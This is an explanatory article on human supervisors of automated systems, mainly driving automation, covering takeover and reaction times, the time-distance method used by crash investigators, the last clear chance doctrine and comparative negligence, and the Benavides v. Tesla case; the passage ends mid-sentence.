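# Reaction time, takeover time and when a human supervisor could have prevented harm

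## The steps of an intervention and the time each takes

Many automated systems have a human supervisor, whose job is to step in when the system fails or reaches its limits. Examples are the driver of a car that steers itself on the motorway, the pilot of an aircraft on autopilot, the operator in a plant's control room, and the engineer who watches a program change files on a live server. After an accident, people often blame the supervisor, saying that he or she could have stepped in. Whether that is true depends on when the supervisor learned of the trouble, how long a person needs to respond, and when the harm became unavoidable. Engineers, lawyers and logicians have each tried to define when a supervisor could have prevented a harm, and their answers differ largely in how they treat those times.

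### From hazard to point of no return

An intervention starts with a fault or hazard, such as a sensor failing or a load falling off a lorry into the lane ahead. The problem later becomes detectable to the machine's sensors, the supervisor's eyes, or both. The machine may then alert the supervisor. In an automated car, the alert is a takeover request, a signal to resume control (called a transition demand in UN and UK rules). Alert latency is the time from the start of the fault or hazard until the supervisor learns of it from the machine.

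*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, divides the person's response into stages. The driver perceives the sound, light or vibration of the takeover request, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals, and acts. Experimenters can time the stages separately by recording when the driver's gaze shifts, when the eyes reach the road and when the hands reach the wheel. They most often measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request or critical event to the person's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

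*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), found that researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others when the driver first makes a deliberate input. Liang and colleagues use the deliberate input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. This is the better measure for judging whether a driver could have prevented harm, because a driver who has only taken hold of the wheel has not yet begun to avoid it.

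The machine then takes time to respond. Brakes build up force, a valve closes, or a program finishes its current operation before stopping. At some point during these steps, the point of no return passes, which is the last moment when an available action would still avoid the harm. It always comes before the harm, sometimes long before, and often without any visible sign.

### The basic test

Prevention is possible only if the responses fit into the time that remains:

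human response time + machine response time ≤ response window

The response window ends at the point of no return. When it should start is disputed, but the simplest choice is the alert. The window is shorter than the time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the collision or system limit that prompted the request. The two are easy to confuse, and giving the time budget as the time the driver "had" counts seconds in which nothing could have helped.

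A worked example shows the gap. A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration:

30² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 60 m

At a constant 30 m/s the car covers those 60 m in 2 s, so braking must begin at least 2 s before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed. This latest moment to brake is the point of no return. If the takeover request comes 7 s before the car would reach the obstacle, the response window is 5 s, and if it comes 4 s before, the window is 2 s. A driver who needs 3 s to start braking stops in time after the earlier request but hits the obstacle after the later one.

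Both requests are typical of those used in research. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which experimenters most often used time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, used conditions close to those in the example. The car drove at 100 km/h, and the request sounded when the collision ahead was 7 s away, while the participants did a memory task. With the example's brakes, this setup would leave a window of about 5.1 s.

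The point of no return in the example is the last moment at which the brakes can start to work in time, so any lag between the pedal and the brakes leaves the driver less time to act. With a lag of half a second, the driver would have 4.5 s after the earlier request and 1.5 s after the later one.

Alert latency shortens the window in the same way. If the load falls into the lane when the car is 7 s away, a machine that detects it and gives the alert at once leaves the full 5 s. For each second of delay, the car travels another 30 m and the window shrinks by one second.

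| Alert latency | Time from request to obstacle | Response window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7 s | 5 s |
| 1 s | 6 s | 4 s |
| 2 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| 3 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 5 s | 2 s | 0 s |

Latency reduces the window by a larger proportion than the time budget. A latency of 3 s cuts the budget by 43 per cent and the window by 60 per cent. With a latency of 5 s, the driver still receives a warning 2 s before the obstacle, but that is too late to avoid the collision. A log of such a crash would show an alert followed by a driver who failed to stop, so the driver would wrongly appear negligent.

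These figures depend on the road and the available actions as well as the driver. On a slippery road that halved the braking to 3.75 m/s², the car would need 120 m to stop, and a request 4 s ahead would arrive exactly at the last moment for braking. If the next lane is empty and the car can move sideways at 5 m/s², it needs about 1 s to shift by 2.5 m, so the last moment for a swerve falls roughly a second later than the last moment for braking at the full 7.5 m/s². The driver can use that extra second only if they know the lane is empty, and checking takes time.

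The machine can also widen the window after sounding the alert. Liang and colleagues describe systems that start slowing the car when they issue the request. If the car in the example slowed at a gentle 1 m/s² from a request made 7 s ahead, the window would grow from 5 s to about 6.5 s. After a request 4 s ahead, the same slowing would add only 0.4 s because the car has too little road left.

Liang and colleagues call takeover time the lower limit of a sufficient time budget, and propose that designers add a buffer to the takeover time they predict. In the example, this buffer must cover at least the 2 s that the braking manoeuvre takes, plus any lag in the machine. Any margin for comfort or for slow drivers would be additional.

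Passing the test does not guarantee a rescue, since a driver with time to spare may still choose the wrong action. A driver who fails it may still reduce the harm by responding. The driver who needs 3 s and gets a request 4 s before reaching the obstacle begins to brake 30 m short of it and hits it at about 21 m/s instead of 30, with half the energy. That driver could not have prevented the collision but might well have prevented a death. Anyone who claims that a supervisor could have prevented "the harm" therefore has to specify which harm they mean.

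### Drivers who must watch and drivers who may look away

How early a driver can be expected to notice trouble depends on what the automation leaves the driver to do. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to classify driving automation, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer features at several levels. The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters most for judging whether a driver could have prevented harm.

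A Level 2 feature controls both steering and speed, but the driver must still watch the road, respond to whatever the feature misses, and take over the whole task immediately when needed. The definition does not guarantee a warning. SAE International stresses that even a driver using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that only keeps the distance to the car in front, should not wait for an alert. In one of its examples, the camera of a lane-keeping feature fails. By design, the feature shows a message and switches itself off at the same instant, so the driver has no time budget and must steer at once.

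A Level 3 feature does all of the driving within set limits, such as slow traffic on certain motorways. The person behind the wheel may look away but must stay "receptive", meaning able to turn their attention to a takeover request and act on it. SAE International illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm, which people can notice without having monitored it. The person is also expected to notice obvious failures that come without a request, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but not mirror glass falling out of its housing. The system must give a timely request and be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" afterwards. The standard doesn't define "several", so requests 4 s and 7 s ahead could both satisfy it, although in the example the 4 s request leaves less than half the window that the 7 s request does.

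At Levels 4 and 5, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop, so safety does not depend on anyone taking over. SAE International uses "supervise" only for Levels 1 and 2, but the Level 3 user is also a supervisor in the broader sense of a person who is expected to intervene.

Most carmakers sell Level 2 systems, but Level 3 remains rare. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, counted three companies with a Level 3 system on the market: Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. By spring 2026, BMW was dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz would probably do the same with its S-Class and EQS, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The analysts point to high cost, weak demand, slow regulators and liability, which they place on the manufacturer at Level 3 and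 on the driver at Level 2. Hands-free Level 2 systems are spreading instead, so the typical supervisor on the road has little to do yet must watch all the time.

### Ability, duty and blame

The complaint that a supervisor "could have stepped in" combines three questions: whether the supervisor was able to prevent the harm, whether they had a duty to do so, and whether they are to blame for it. The basic test concerns ability. Duty comes from a role, a law, a contract or a set of instructions. Blame usually requires some failure of duty, and it also depends on what the supervisor knew, what excuses they had, and how they came to be in that position.

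Whether someone has a duty to intervene is a separate question from whether they can prevent the harm. A Level 3 user who needs 3 s to take over and gets a request 4 s before a collision has a duty to respond but cannot prevent the collision in the remaining 1 s. A passenger in a Level 4 car who happens to see the obstacle early and has a stop button within reach can prevent the collision but has no such duty under SAE International's scheme, although they may still have some moral obligation to act.

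Inattention makes it harder to judge whether a driver could have prevented a crash. The summary page of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) says that a driver who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on "still has the role of driver", because a role depends on what the design expects of someone, not on what they actually do. Suppose a load falls in front of a Level 2 driver who is reading a message on a phone. By the time the driver looks up, there may be too little time left to prevent the crash. Most people would still blame the driver for not putting the phone down a few seconds earlier, when the driver could still have prevented it.

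That reasoning assumes that the driver could have kept watching. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance for engineers of automated vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf question whether an average driver can reasonably be expected to stay vigilant while Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving. They also warn that safety drivers, who ride in automated cars during road tests, may become less effective as the cars improve, because they so rarely need to intervene. If hardly anyone can sustain the attention that a role demands, the supervisor is much less to blame for not watching, and the designer is somewhat more to blame. The driver still bears some blame, because under J3016 a Level 2 driver decides when to switch the feature on, and a driver who notices their attention slipping can switch it off.

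Drivers may also take over more slowly than they are able to. Zhang and colleagues separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly, and cite an experiment in which drivers given a 60 s countdown took almost 20 s on average. Those drivers almost certainly could have acted sooner. Similarly, a driver who brakes after 6 s when the window was 5 s may have been able to brake sooner. Judging what that driver could have done requires a standard from outside the crash, and proposals for that standard differ.

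Crash investigators and some vehicle regulations use a standard reaction time to judge whether a driver could have avoided a crash. Under the last clear chance doctrine in negligence law, the question is which party had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. In logics of choice over time, such as the STIT ("sees to it that") family, a harm is preventable if the person had another choice that would have averted it. Logics of strategy with deadlines also require that the person's reactions, including any delays, arrive before time runs out. In probabilistic accounts, responsibility is a matter of degree and rises with the chance that the person would have reacted in time. Those who build and deploy the system have a duty to give the supervisor enough time to react, and a supervisor having had too little time is evidence that they failed in that duty.

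## A standard reaction time as the test of avoidability

Crash investigators can rarely find out how fast a particular driver could react, so many use a standard perception-reaction time in the basic test instead. This is the time from the appearance of a hazard to the start of the driver's response, usually when the foot touches the brake.

There is a good case for judging drivers by a standard reaction time. A published figure gives the same result for two drivers in identical crashes, and lawyers on both sides can work out that result before a trial. The court can make the standard lenient by choosing a figure that almost all drivers meet. The figure does not have to match the actual reaction time of the driver on trial. A speed limit of 50 km/h is workable even though driving does not become dangerous at exactly 50, and one could similarly defend 1.5 s as the reaction time the law requires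 of every driver.

Fixed figures for reaction time appear in case law. *Small but useful Detail on Road Stopping Distances*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a German legal commentary on a ruling by the Federal Court of Justice. The court allowed just under one second in total for the driver to react to an unexpected event and the brakes to respond.

### The time-distance method

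The time-distance method converts the basic test from times into distances. James Green (2003), in *Forensic Engineering Analysis of Total Reaction Time*, puts it as an inequality:

reaction distance + avoidance distance < distance available

An investigator who expects the driver to brake works through it in four steps:

1. Estimate the vehicle's speed from tyre marks, damage or recorded data.
2. Establish how far the vehicle was from the hazard when the hazard became visible, if necessary by re-enacting the scene.
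3. Multiply the speed by the standard reaction time to get the distance covered before braking starts.
4. Add the braking distance and compare the total with the distance from step 2.

James Green describes a case in which a lorry travelling at 40 mph at night hit two cyclists dressed in black and sharing one unlit bicycle. Green put a dummy in similar clothes on a similar bicycle, had five people approach it in a similar lorry, and from their runs took 24 m as the distance at which a driver would recognise it. The lorry needed 43 m for braking alone, so the driver could not have stopped in time even with an instant reaction. In another case, a motorcyclist fleeing the police at 90 mph hit a trailer that test observers could see from 350 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the rider needed 179 m to stop. The choice of reaction time made no difference to either result. It matters only when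 the available distance is long enough to stop with one plausible reaction time but too short with another.

### Where the figures come from

Investigators who use 1.1 s for a typical driver and 1.6 s for a slow one rely on a single experiment, which Olson and Sivak published in 1986. Marc Green describes it in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*. The 49 drivers aged 18 to 40 and 15 aged 50 to 84 knew only that they were in a study of driver behaviour. After driving for 10 to 15 minutes on a quiet rural road, at 43 to 50 km/h in daylight, they came up a hill and saw a block of foam in their lane about 46 m ahead. The median time to press the brake was about 1.1 s, and 95 per cent of drivers pressed it within about 1.6 s.

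Olson and Sivak wanted to time the response from the moment the driver noticed the block, so they had each driver repeat the route and point out where they had first seen it. Their times therefore leave out any period when the block was in view but unnoticed. The times also depend on a sighting made when the driver already knew the block was there.

The customary 1.5 s goes back to Olson's reviews of the literature, including *Driver Perception Response Time* (1989). *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) quotes his conclusion that 85 to 95 per cent of drivers respond within about 1.5 s when the stimulus is reasonably clear and the situation fairly straightforward. He put the minimum at about 0.75 s.

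A driver who brakes after 1.6 s is slow by Olson's account but about average in other experiments. In Lerner's *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* (1993), unsuspecting people were driving their own cars on real roads when a large barrel rolled towards the road ahead. A table in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) gives a mean of 1.51 s for 56 drivers in Lerner's research, with the slowest 5 per cent taking more than 2.2 s.

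The 2.5 s figure comes from road design, where engineers use it to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see on a bend or over a crest. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), the manual of the American association of state highway officials, says that the figure should cover nearly all drivers under most conditions, and that 2.5 s was enough for about 90 per cent of drivers in one study. Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023) identifies that study as Johansson and Rumar (1971).

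According to Trafitec's *Reaktionstid med fokus paa aeldre trafikanter* (2023), police stopped motorists and asked them to brake as soon as they heard a horn, which would sound somewhere in the next 10 km. The experimenters timed 321 drivers from the start of the horn until their brake lights came on. These drivers were expecting the signal, so a further experiment used a buzzer inside the car that sounded at long, random intervals. Comparing the two experiments gave a correction factor of 1.35 for surprise.

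Safe Home Alabama's *Relationships Among Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Decel Rates, & Crash Outcomes* instead traces AASHTO's current value to experiments in Texas in the mid-1990s. Those experiments may have confirmed the figure, but they are unlikely to be its origin, since the 1994 manual already contained it.

The 2.5 s figure is deliberately generous because a road has to work for slow drivers too, but it isn't an upper limit on human reaction times. For places where drivers face complex decisions, AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) allows between 3.0 and 9.1 s before the manoeuvre begins. Savolainen and colleagues recommend lowering the basic figure to 2.2 s, the 90th percentile of reaction times in crashes and near-crashes recorded by instrumented cars in ordinary use. Germany's road design standard is 2.0 s, but the court there allowed under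 a second, so a driver who reacts within the time the road was designed for can still be too slow for the court.

### A pedestrian at 35 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian becomes visible 35 m ahead and stays in the car's path. Stopping takes 13.8 m, which leaves 21.2 m for the driver's reaction. The car covers that in 1.53 s, so a driver who takes longer to react hits the pedestrian.

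| Reaction time | Origin of the figure | Distance needed to stop | Result at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | German court, rounded up | 27.7 m | Stops |
| 1.1 s | Olson and Sivak, median | 29.1 m | Stops |
| 1.5 s | Customary figure | 34.6 m | Stops |
| 1.6 s | Olson and Sivak, 95th percentile | 36.0 m | Hits at 13 km/h |
| 2.2 s | Savolainen and colleagues, 90th percentile | 44.3 m | Hits at 41 km/h |
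| 2.5 s | US road design | 48.5 m | Hits at 49 km/h |

A prosecution expert could use a reaction time of 1.5 s and call the crash avoidable, while a defence expert could use 1.6 s and call it unavoidable. Both could cite Olson and do the arithmetic correctly.

The result is just as sensitive to the other inputs. With a 1.5 s reaction, the car hits the pedestrian if it was travelling faster than 50.4 km/h or braking at less than 6.8 m/s². Marc Green writes in *Driver Reaction Time* that brakes need about 0.3 s to take full effect in an emergency. Assuming half the full braking force during that time, as he suggests, adds about 2 m to the stopping distance, enough for the car to hit the pedestrian. The assumed 7 m/s² is close to the average that Savolainen and colleagues report for urban and low-speed roads, but a tenth of drivers there braked at 4.6 m/s² or less. A driver who braked that gently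 would have had to start braking within about 1 s to avoid the collision.

Such a narrow margin is a problem for any rule with a threshold, and a defender of the standard could reply that courts accept thresholds elsewhere. Someone driving at 51 km/h where the limit is 50 is still speeding. This reply works if the standard reaction time is purely a rule about what drivers must do. It is weaker when an expert presents the figure as evidence of what a driver could have done, because that is a factual claim and the measurements have to support it.

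### Expectation

The same person reacts at very different speeds depending on what they expect. Marc Green reviewed the brake-time literature in 2000 and sorted the results into three classes. Drivers take about 0.7 s when they know they will probably have to brake, about 1.25 s for common but unexpected signals, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 s for surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. If the pedestrian in the example had become visible at 33 m, a driver who reacted in 1.25 s would have stopped in time, but one who took 1.5 s would not. The investigator would then have to decide whether a pedestrian at that spot was a surprise, which cannot be read from a table of reaction times.

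Marc Green now regrets that many people took these averages as standard values. He begins his own summary by warning that no standard reaction time exists. He also argues that Olson and Sivak's results are too short for most real crashes. Their drivers were fresh, knew they were being observed, and had the obstacle directly in front of them in good light on an empty road. Drivers take longer to respond to an object approaching from the side because they first have to move their eyes to it. Having to choose between two bad options, such as a ditch and oncoming traffic, can delay the response much more. The older group showed no slowing, but it had only 15 members and some were as young as 50.

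Coley and colleagues found that braking times varied widely with the situation, even within a single driving simulator. Drivers braked after an average of 0.85 s when a pedestrian or a car emerged into their path, 1.53 s when a motorway gantry collapsed ahead of them, and 3.52 s when a stationary vehicle came into view in the distance.

The crash reconstructionist Jeffrey Muttart responded to this variation by trying to predict a reaction time for each set of conditions. The Royal Society's *Forensic collision investigation* (2022), a primer for UK judges, describes his computer program, I.DRR. The user enters details such as the type of hazard, the manoeuvres and the lighting, and receives a likely reaction time. Coley and colleagues checked Muttart's equations against their simulator results and found that the equations could overestimate reaction times to emerging pedestrians and cars.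 For the stationary vehicle, one equation covered only the faster drivers, and another produced a range 5 s wide, too wide to be much use to a court.

Marc Green, in *Perception-Reaction Time (PRT) Programs*, objects that a program will produce a number even for the many common crashes, particularly at night, for which there are no reliable data. He accepts that such a program can be useful to someone who has read the underlying studies. Muttart's approach is still better than using one figure for every crash, because a critic can challenge each input separately. But the user has to choose those inputs, and Coley and colleagues found that some choices change the answer a great deal.

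### Urgency

Even when the reaction time is chosen for the right conditions, another objection to the time-distance method is that it treats reaction time as a fixed delay that begins when the hazard appears. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) examined how drivers brake in real rear-end conflicts and concluded that this is the wrong model.

They collected recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. From the video they measured how quickly the image of the vehicle ahead was growing, an effect known as looming. Their measure of urgency was the image's rate of growth divided by its size, roughly one divided by the time left before a collision. It rises from 0.4 per second when the collision is 2.5 s away to 0.8 per second at 1.25 s.

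Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after this measure reached a certain level, and even sooner in more urgent situations. When the vehicle ahead slows gradually, its brake lights may come on several seconds before the measure reaches that level. An investigator who times the reaction from the brake lights will record a slow one, even though the driver responded quickly once the danger was clear.

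The verdict "the driver had 4 s and needed only 1.5" is questionable because drivers with 4 s do not necessarily start to brake after 1.5 s. The situation may not yet look dangerous at that point. Marc Green gives the example of a driver who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead and waits until it is time to brake, which nobody would call a slow reaction.

The driver with 4 s may still have been able to brake earlier. People often use the time they believe they have, as did the drivers who took almost 20 s over a 60 s countdown. The finding by Markkula and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what drivers do, but weaker evidence of what they could do if they tried. The finding can also count against a driver. Markkula and colleagues cite Summala's criticism of Green's 2000 review, that reactions to highly unexpected events can fall to 1 s or less if the situation is urgent enough. Their own data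 come only from conflicts with a vehicle ahead in the same lane. When a pedestrian steps out at close range, the hazard becomes visible and urgent at almost the same moment, so a fixed delay is a more reasonable approximation.

### Drivers who crash and drivers who escape

Marc Green, in *Why Perception-Response Time (PRT) Is Not Like Gravity*, lists several studies in which drivers who crashed did not react more slowly than drivers who narrowly avoided a crash. These results suggest that slow reactions are not a main cause of crashes. Muttart (2005) found no relationship between reaction time and involvement in a collision. In a simulator study by Durrani, Lee and Shah (2021), drivers who crashed often had shorter reaction times than the average for those who escaped. Ba and colleagues (2016) found that the two groups had similar reaction times and differed mainly in how well they anticipated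 the hazard.

The arithmetic still holds. In the pedestrian example, a driver who brakes a tenth of a second sooner does stop. The pattern is probably due largely to urgency, since drivers who crash tend to have had the least time, and people react faster when they have less time. Given these studies, it is risky to infer from a crash that the driver reacted slowly. The studies also suggest that the best opportunity to prevent a crash often comes before the hazard appears. A driver who had already slowed to 45 km/h would have stopped in 31.2 m even with a reaction time of 1.6 s.

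### How experts use the figures now

Many practitioners would say that these objections describe bad practice. Coley and colleagues advise investigators to find out how Olson arrived at his range and adjust it to the event. Exponent's *Understanding Driver Response Time* (2025), which summarises a chapter for lawyers by two of the consultancy's experts, recommends a range of times for each kind of scenario. The expert combines the range with the vehicle's braking and the distance available, and asks whether an alert, attentive and unimpaired driver could have avoided the crash. Researchers are also filling gaps in the data. For example, the simulator study *Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians* (2018) examined responses to pedestrians who run across from the far kerb.

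Letting experts adjust the range is a fair reply to the criticism that investigators apply one number to everything. But it also removes much of the standard's appeal, because two experts can adjust the range differently, and the parties can no longer predict the verdict from a published figure.

The Royal Society's primer for judges is stricter. Crash investigators often state exactly how long a driver should have taken to detect a hazard, but according to the primer, this has no scientific basis. Even an alert driver in good daylight may take from 0.5 to 3.5 s or more, and no formula reliably gives the extra time needed for darkness or fatigue. If the case turns on reaction time, the court should establish whether the expert understands what affects it and how uncertain the estimate is. Judges should also remember that the person reconstructing the crash knows there was a hazard to see,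 whereas the driver did not.

How an expert should report a range depends partly on the court. According to the Royal Society, UK police have traditionally given the person who may be to blame the benefit of the doubt, for example by stating the lowest speed that fits the evidence. They are now moving towards best estimates of speed, which civil courts often require. The same choice arises with reaction times. A criminal court that allowed the driver in the example a 2.2 s reaction would find that the car needed 44.3 m to stop, so the prosecution would fail to show that the crash was avoidable. A civil court using the 1.3 s average that Savolainen and colleagues report would find that 31.8 m was enough. The two findings are compatible because the criminal court needs proof that the crash was avoidable, while the civil court needs only to find that it probably was.

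An expert can report how much time the driver had to react instead of choosing a standard reaction time. In the example, the car would have stopped in time if the driver had started to brake within 1.53 s. Roughly nine in ten of Olson and Sivak's drivers reacted that quickly, but only about half of Lerner's did. The court would then have to decide which experiment was more like the crash, and how many drivers must be able to avoid a collision before it blames a driver who didn't.

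## The last clear chance and fault divided between parties

Many accidents involve more than one mistake. A court may find both that a driver could have braked in time and that someone else should never have left an obstacle in the road. Under the doctrine of the last clear chance, the party who had the final opportunity to avoid the accident and carelessly failed to take it bears the whole loss.

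English judges developed the last clear chance doctrine to soften an older rule. Under that rule, a claimant's own carelessness, called contributory negligence, defeated the claim completely, however careless the defendant had been. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), for example, a man riding through Derby as fast as his horse could go struck an obstruction that someone else had wrongly left in the road. He recovered nothing, because he would have seen it if he had taken ordinary care.

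An 1842 case about a donkey changed this. Whitney's *Davies v. Mann*, a case brief for an economics course, reproduces the judgments. The owner had tied the donkey's forefeet together and left it to graze on a public highway. A wagon drawn by three horses came down a slope at "a smartish pace", with its driver some way behind the horses, and ran over the donkey. The trial judge told the jurors to find for the owner if the driver could have avoided the accident by ordinary care, and they awarded the owner 40 shillings.

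The defendant's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing from Butterfield that when both sides are at fault, neither can sue. The Court of Exchequer disagreed. One judge explained that a claimant's negligence defeats the claim only if the claimant could have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence by taking ordinary care. The rider in Butterfield could have stopped before the obstruction, but the donkey could not get out of the wagon's way.

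### What makes a chance clear

Under sections 479 and 480 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, being the last to act is not enough to make a defendant liable. The defendant must have had an existing opportunity to avoid the harm and negligently failed to use it, and must have known about the danger or, in some cases, been at fault for not knowing. Whether actual knowledge is required depends on whether the claimant was helpless or merely inattentive.

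Section 479 covers helpless claimants, who can no longer save themselves by taking care, such as a careless cyclist who has fallen and lies pinned under the bicycle. An approaching driver who fails to stop is liable if he or she knew of the cyclist's situation and had reason to realise the danger. The driver is also liable if he or she failed to see the cyclist because of not keeping a proper lookout, for example while looking at a phone.

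Section 480 covers claimants who are inattentive but could still discover the danger in time by looking, such as a pedestrian who walks into the road while reading a message. The pedestrian can recover only if the driver actually knew of the pedestrian's situation, had reason to realise that the pedestrian was not paying attention, and then failed to take care. If neither was looking, the doctrine does not help the pedestrian, since either could have prevented the accident by looking up.

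Under both sections, the defendant must have had enough time to act. In the earlier pedestrian example, about half of Lerner's drivers would have braked too late, so any chance to avoid that collision was hardly clear.

### From all or nothing to percentages

The best argument for the doctrine comes from Davies. One of the judges reasoned that if a claimant's carelessness excused everyone who came along later, a man might justify driving over someone asleep in the road. The person with the last chance is often the only one who can still prevent the harm, so the law has good reason to make that person act. The rule is also fairly simple to apply, because a court has to decide who could have acted last but doesn't have to measure each party's share of the fault.

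The doctrine also helped claimants who would otherwise have received nothing. California's Supreme Court abolished it in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (Sullivan, 1975), which explains that the state's legislators had adopted it in 1872 to avoid the harsher law of New York, where any contributory negligence defeated a claim.

One evening in 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic towards a service station in Los Angeles. A taxi came over the crest of a hill at about 30 mph, drove through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi driver had been going too fast and that Li had turned when the taxi was dangerously close. Because Li was also negligent, she recovered no damages.

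The Supreme Court decided that each party should instead pay in proportion to its fault. Under this rule, called pure comparative negligence, a claimant who is 60 per cent at fault recovers 40 per cent of the loss. Nineteen states used a version that denied damages to claimants whose fault equalled or exceeded the defendant's. Sullivan rejected that version because someone 49 per cent at fault would recover 51 per cent of the damages, while someone 50 per cent at fault would recover nothing.

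Once courts could divide fault between the parties, they had little reason to keep the last clear chance doctrine. Keeping it would have given a careless claimant full compensation whenever the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm, which Sullivan called a "windfall". Several states nevertheless kept the doctrine alongside comparative negligence.

Sullivan conceded that jurors may struggle to put a percentage on fault, may simply average their guesses, and may find it hard to judge someone who is not a party to the case. But jurors under the old rule had often reduced a careless claimant's damages anyway, without guidance. Richardson, writing for the same court in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), extended comparative negligence to claims over defective products, so a careless user and the maker of a faulty machine can share a loss.

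### A handover with 5 s or 2 s

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself towards a stationary lorry. Because of the manufacturer's negligence, the car detects the lorry late and only then issues a takeover request. The driver, who was entitled to look away until then, needs 3 s to start braking. The car hits the lorry, and the driver sues the manufacturer for a loss of $100,000.

With a response window of 5 s, the driver could have stopped but carelessly failed to. The driver had the last clear chance, so under the old rules the driver would recover nothing, like the rider in Derby. If the jury can divide fault, it might put 60 per cent on the driver and 40 per cent on the manufacturer, and the driver would recover $40,000.

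With a 2 s window, the driver could not have braked in time and was not negligent, so the manufacturer pays for the whole loss under either approach. The requirement that the chance be clear therefore protects a supervisor whom the machine alerts too late, but only if the court measures the response window and not the longer time budget.

The two approaches differ most when the time available is close to the time the driver needs. The shares of fault in this table are invented for illustration.

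| Response window | Could the driver brake in time? | Driver recovers under the last chance rule | Driver's share if the jury divides fault | Driver recovers if the jury divides fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Yes | $0 | 60% | $40,000 |
| 3.1 s | Yes | $0 | 10% | $90,000 |
| 2.9 s | No | $100,000 | 0% | $100,000 |
| 2.0 s | No | $100,000 | 0% | $100,000 |

Under the last clear chance rule, a difference of 0.2 s moves the entire loss from one party to the other, even though experts cannot reliably establish a difference that small. A jury that divides fault can recognise that a driver with 0.1 s to spare made a much smaller mistake than one with 2 s to spare. It can also hold the manufacturer partly responsible for the late detection of the lorry, even though the driver could have made up for the delay.

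Under the last clear chance rule, the order of the mistakes matters more than how serious they were. Suppose the driver of a Level 2 car makes the first mistake by reading a phone instead of watching the road. By the time the car is close to the lorry, no human could react fast enough. The automatic brakes could still stop the car, but they fail because of a programming error. If the court treats what the sensors detected as the manufacturer's knowledge, and the brake failure as its negligence, the manufacturer had the last clear chance and pays the full $100,000.

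In both versions, the party who made the first mistake escapes the loss, as did the donkey's owner and the man who blocked the road in Derby. This is defensible when the second party knew of the danger and ignored it, but much harder to defend when a manufacturer sells thousands of cars with the same fault and each driver has 3.1 s to make up for it.

No court appears to have applied the last clear chance doctrine itself to a handover from an automated system. The doctrine survives mainly where contributory negligence still defeats a claim. It is also hard to apply to manufacturers, because they make most of their mistakes at the design stage, long before anyone is in danger, and usually cannot step in just before a crash. A transfer period fixed by statute, as some have proposed, would avoid part of the problem by specifying how much time the driver must have to take over.

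### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami had to divide fault between a driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving home in April 2019 in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts his testimony that he was on the phone to an airline, dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 60 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit an SUV parked on the far side of the junction. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

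McGee had plenty of time to prevent the crash. Tesla (2025) states in its motion against the verdict that his foot had been on the accelerator for at least the last 20 s, which stopped the cruise control from braking. It also says the car gave him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 s. This is Tesla's account, but McGee admitted that he would have braked and avoided the crash if he had been paying attention. At 62 mph, a car that brakes at 7.5 m/s², as in the earlier example, needs about 51 m to stop. McGee could therefore have avoided the SUV by braking as late as 1.8 s before impact.

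Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, whatever defects the car may have had. This argument resembles the last clear chance doctrine, because it puts all the blame on McGee for not preventing the crash when he could have done so up to the last moments. The doctrine itself did not apply, because Benavides and Angulo were not at fault.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had missed chances to prevent the crash much earlier. As Marquette Law School explains, the instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways, but McGee could switch it on elsewhere. The system measured his attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. If he ignored its warnings, it locked him out of Autopilot, but he could end the lockout by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 lockouts in three months, including one on the drive that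 ended in the crash.

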